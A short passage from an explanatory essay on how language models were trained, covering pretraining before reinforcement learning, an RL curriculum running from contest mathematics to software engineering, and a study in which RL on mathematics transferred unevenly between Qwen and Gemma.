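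The claim about order held up worst, at least as people stated it in the 2010s. Developers built the predictor first and the agent second, and the chess results suggest that reversing these stages wastes computing power. Within the RL stage, however, developers followed something like the old plan. They began with contest mathematics and programming, which, like games, have clear rules and automatic scoring, and then moved on to longer jobs such as software engineering.

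Reinforcement learning on language models still transfers unreliably from one kind of task to another. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.
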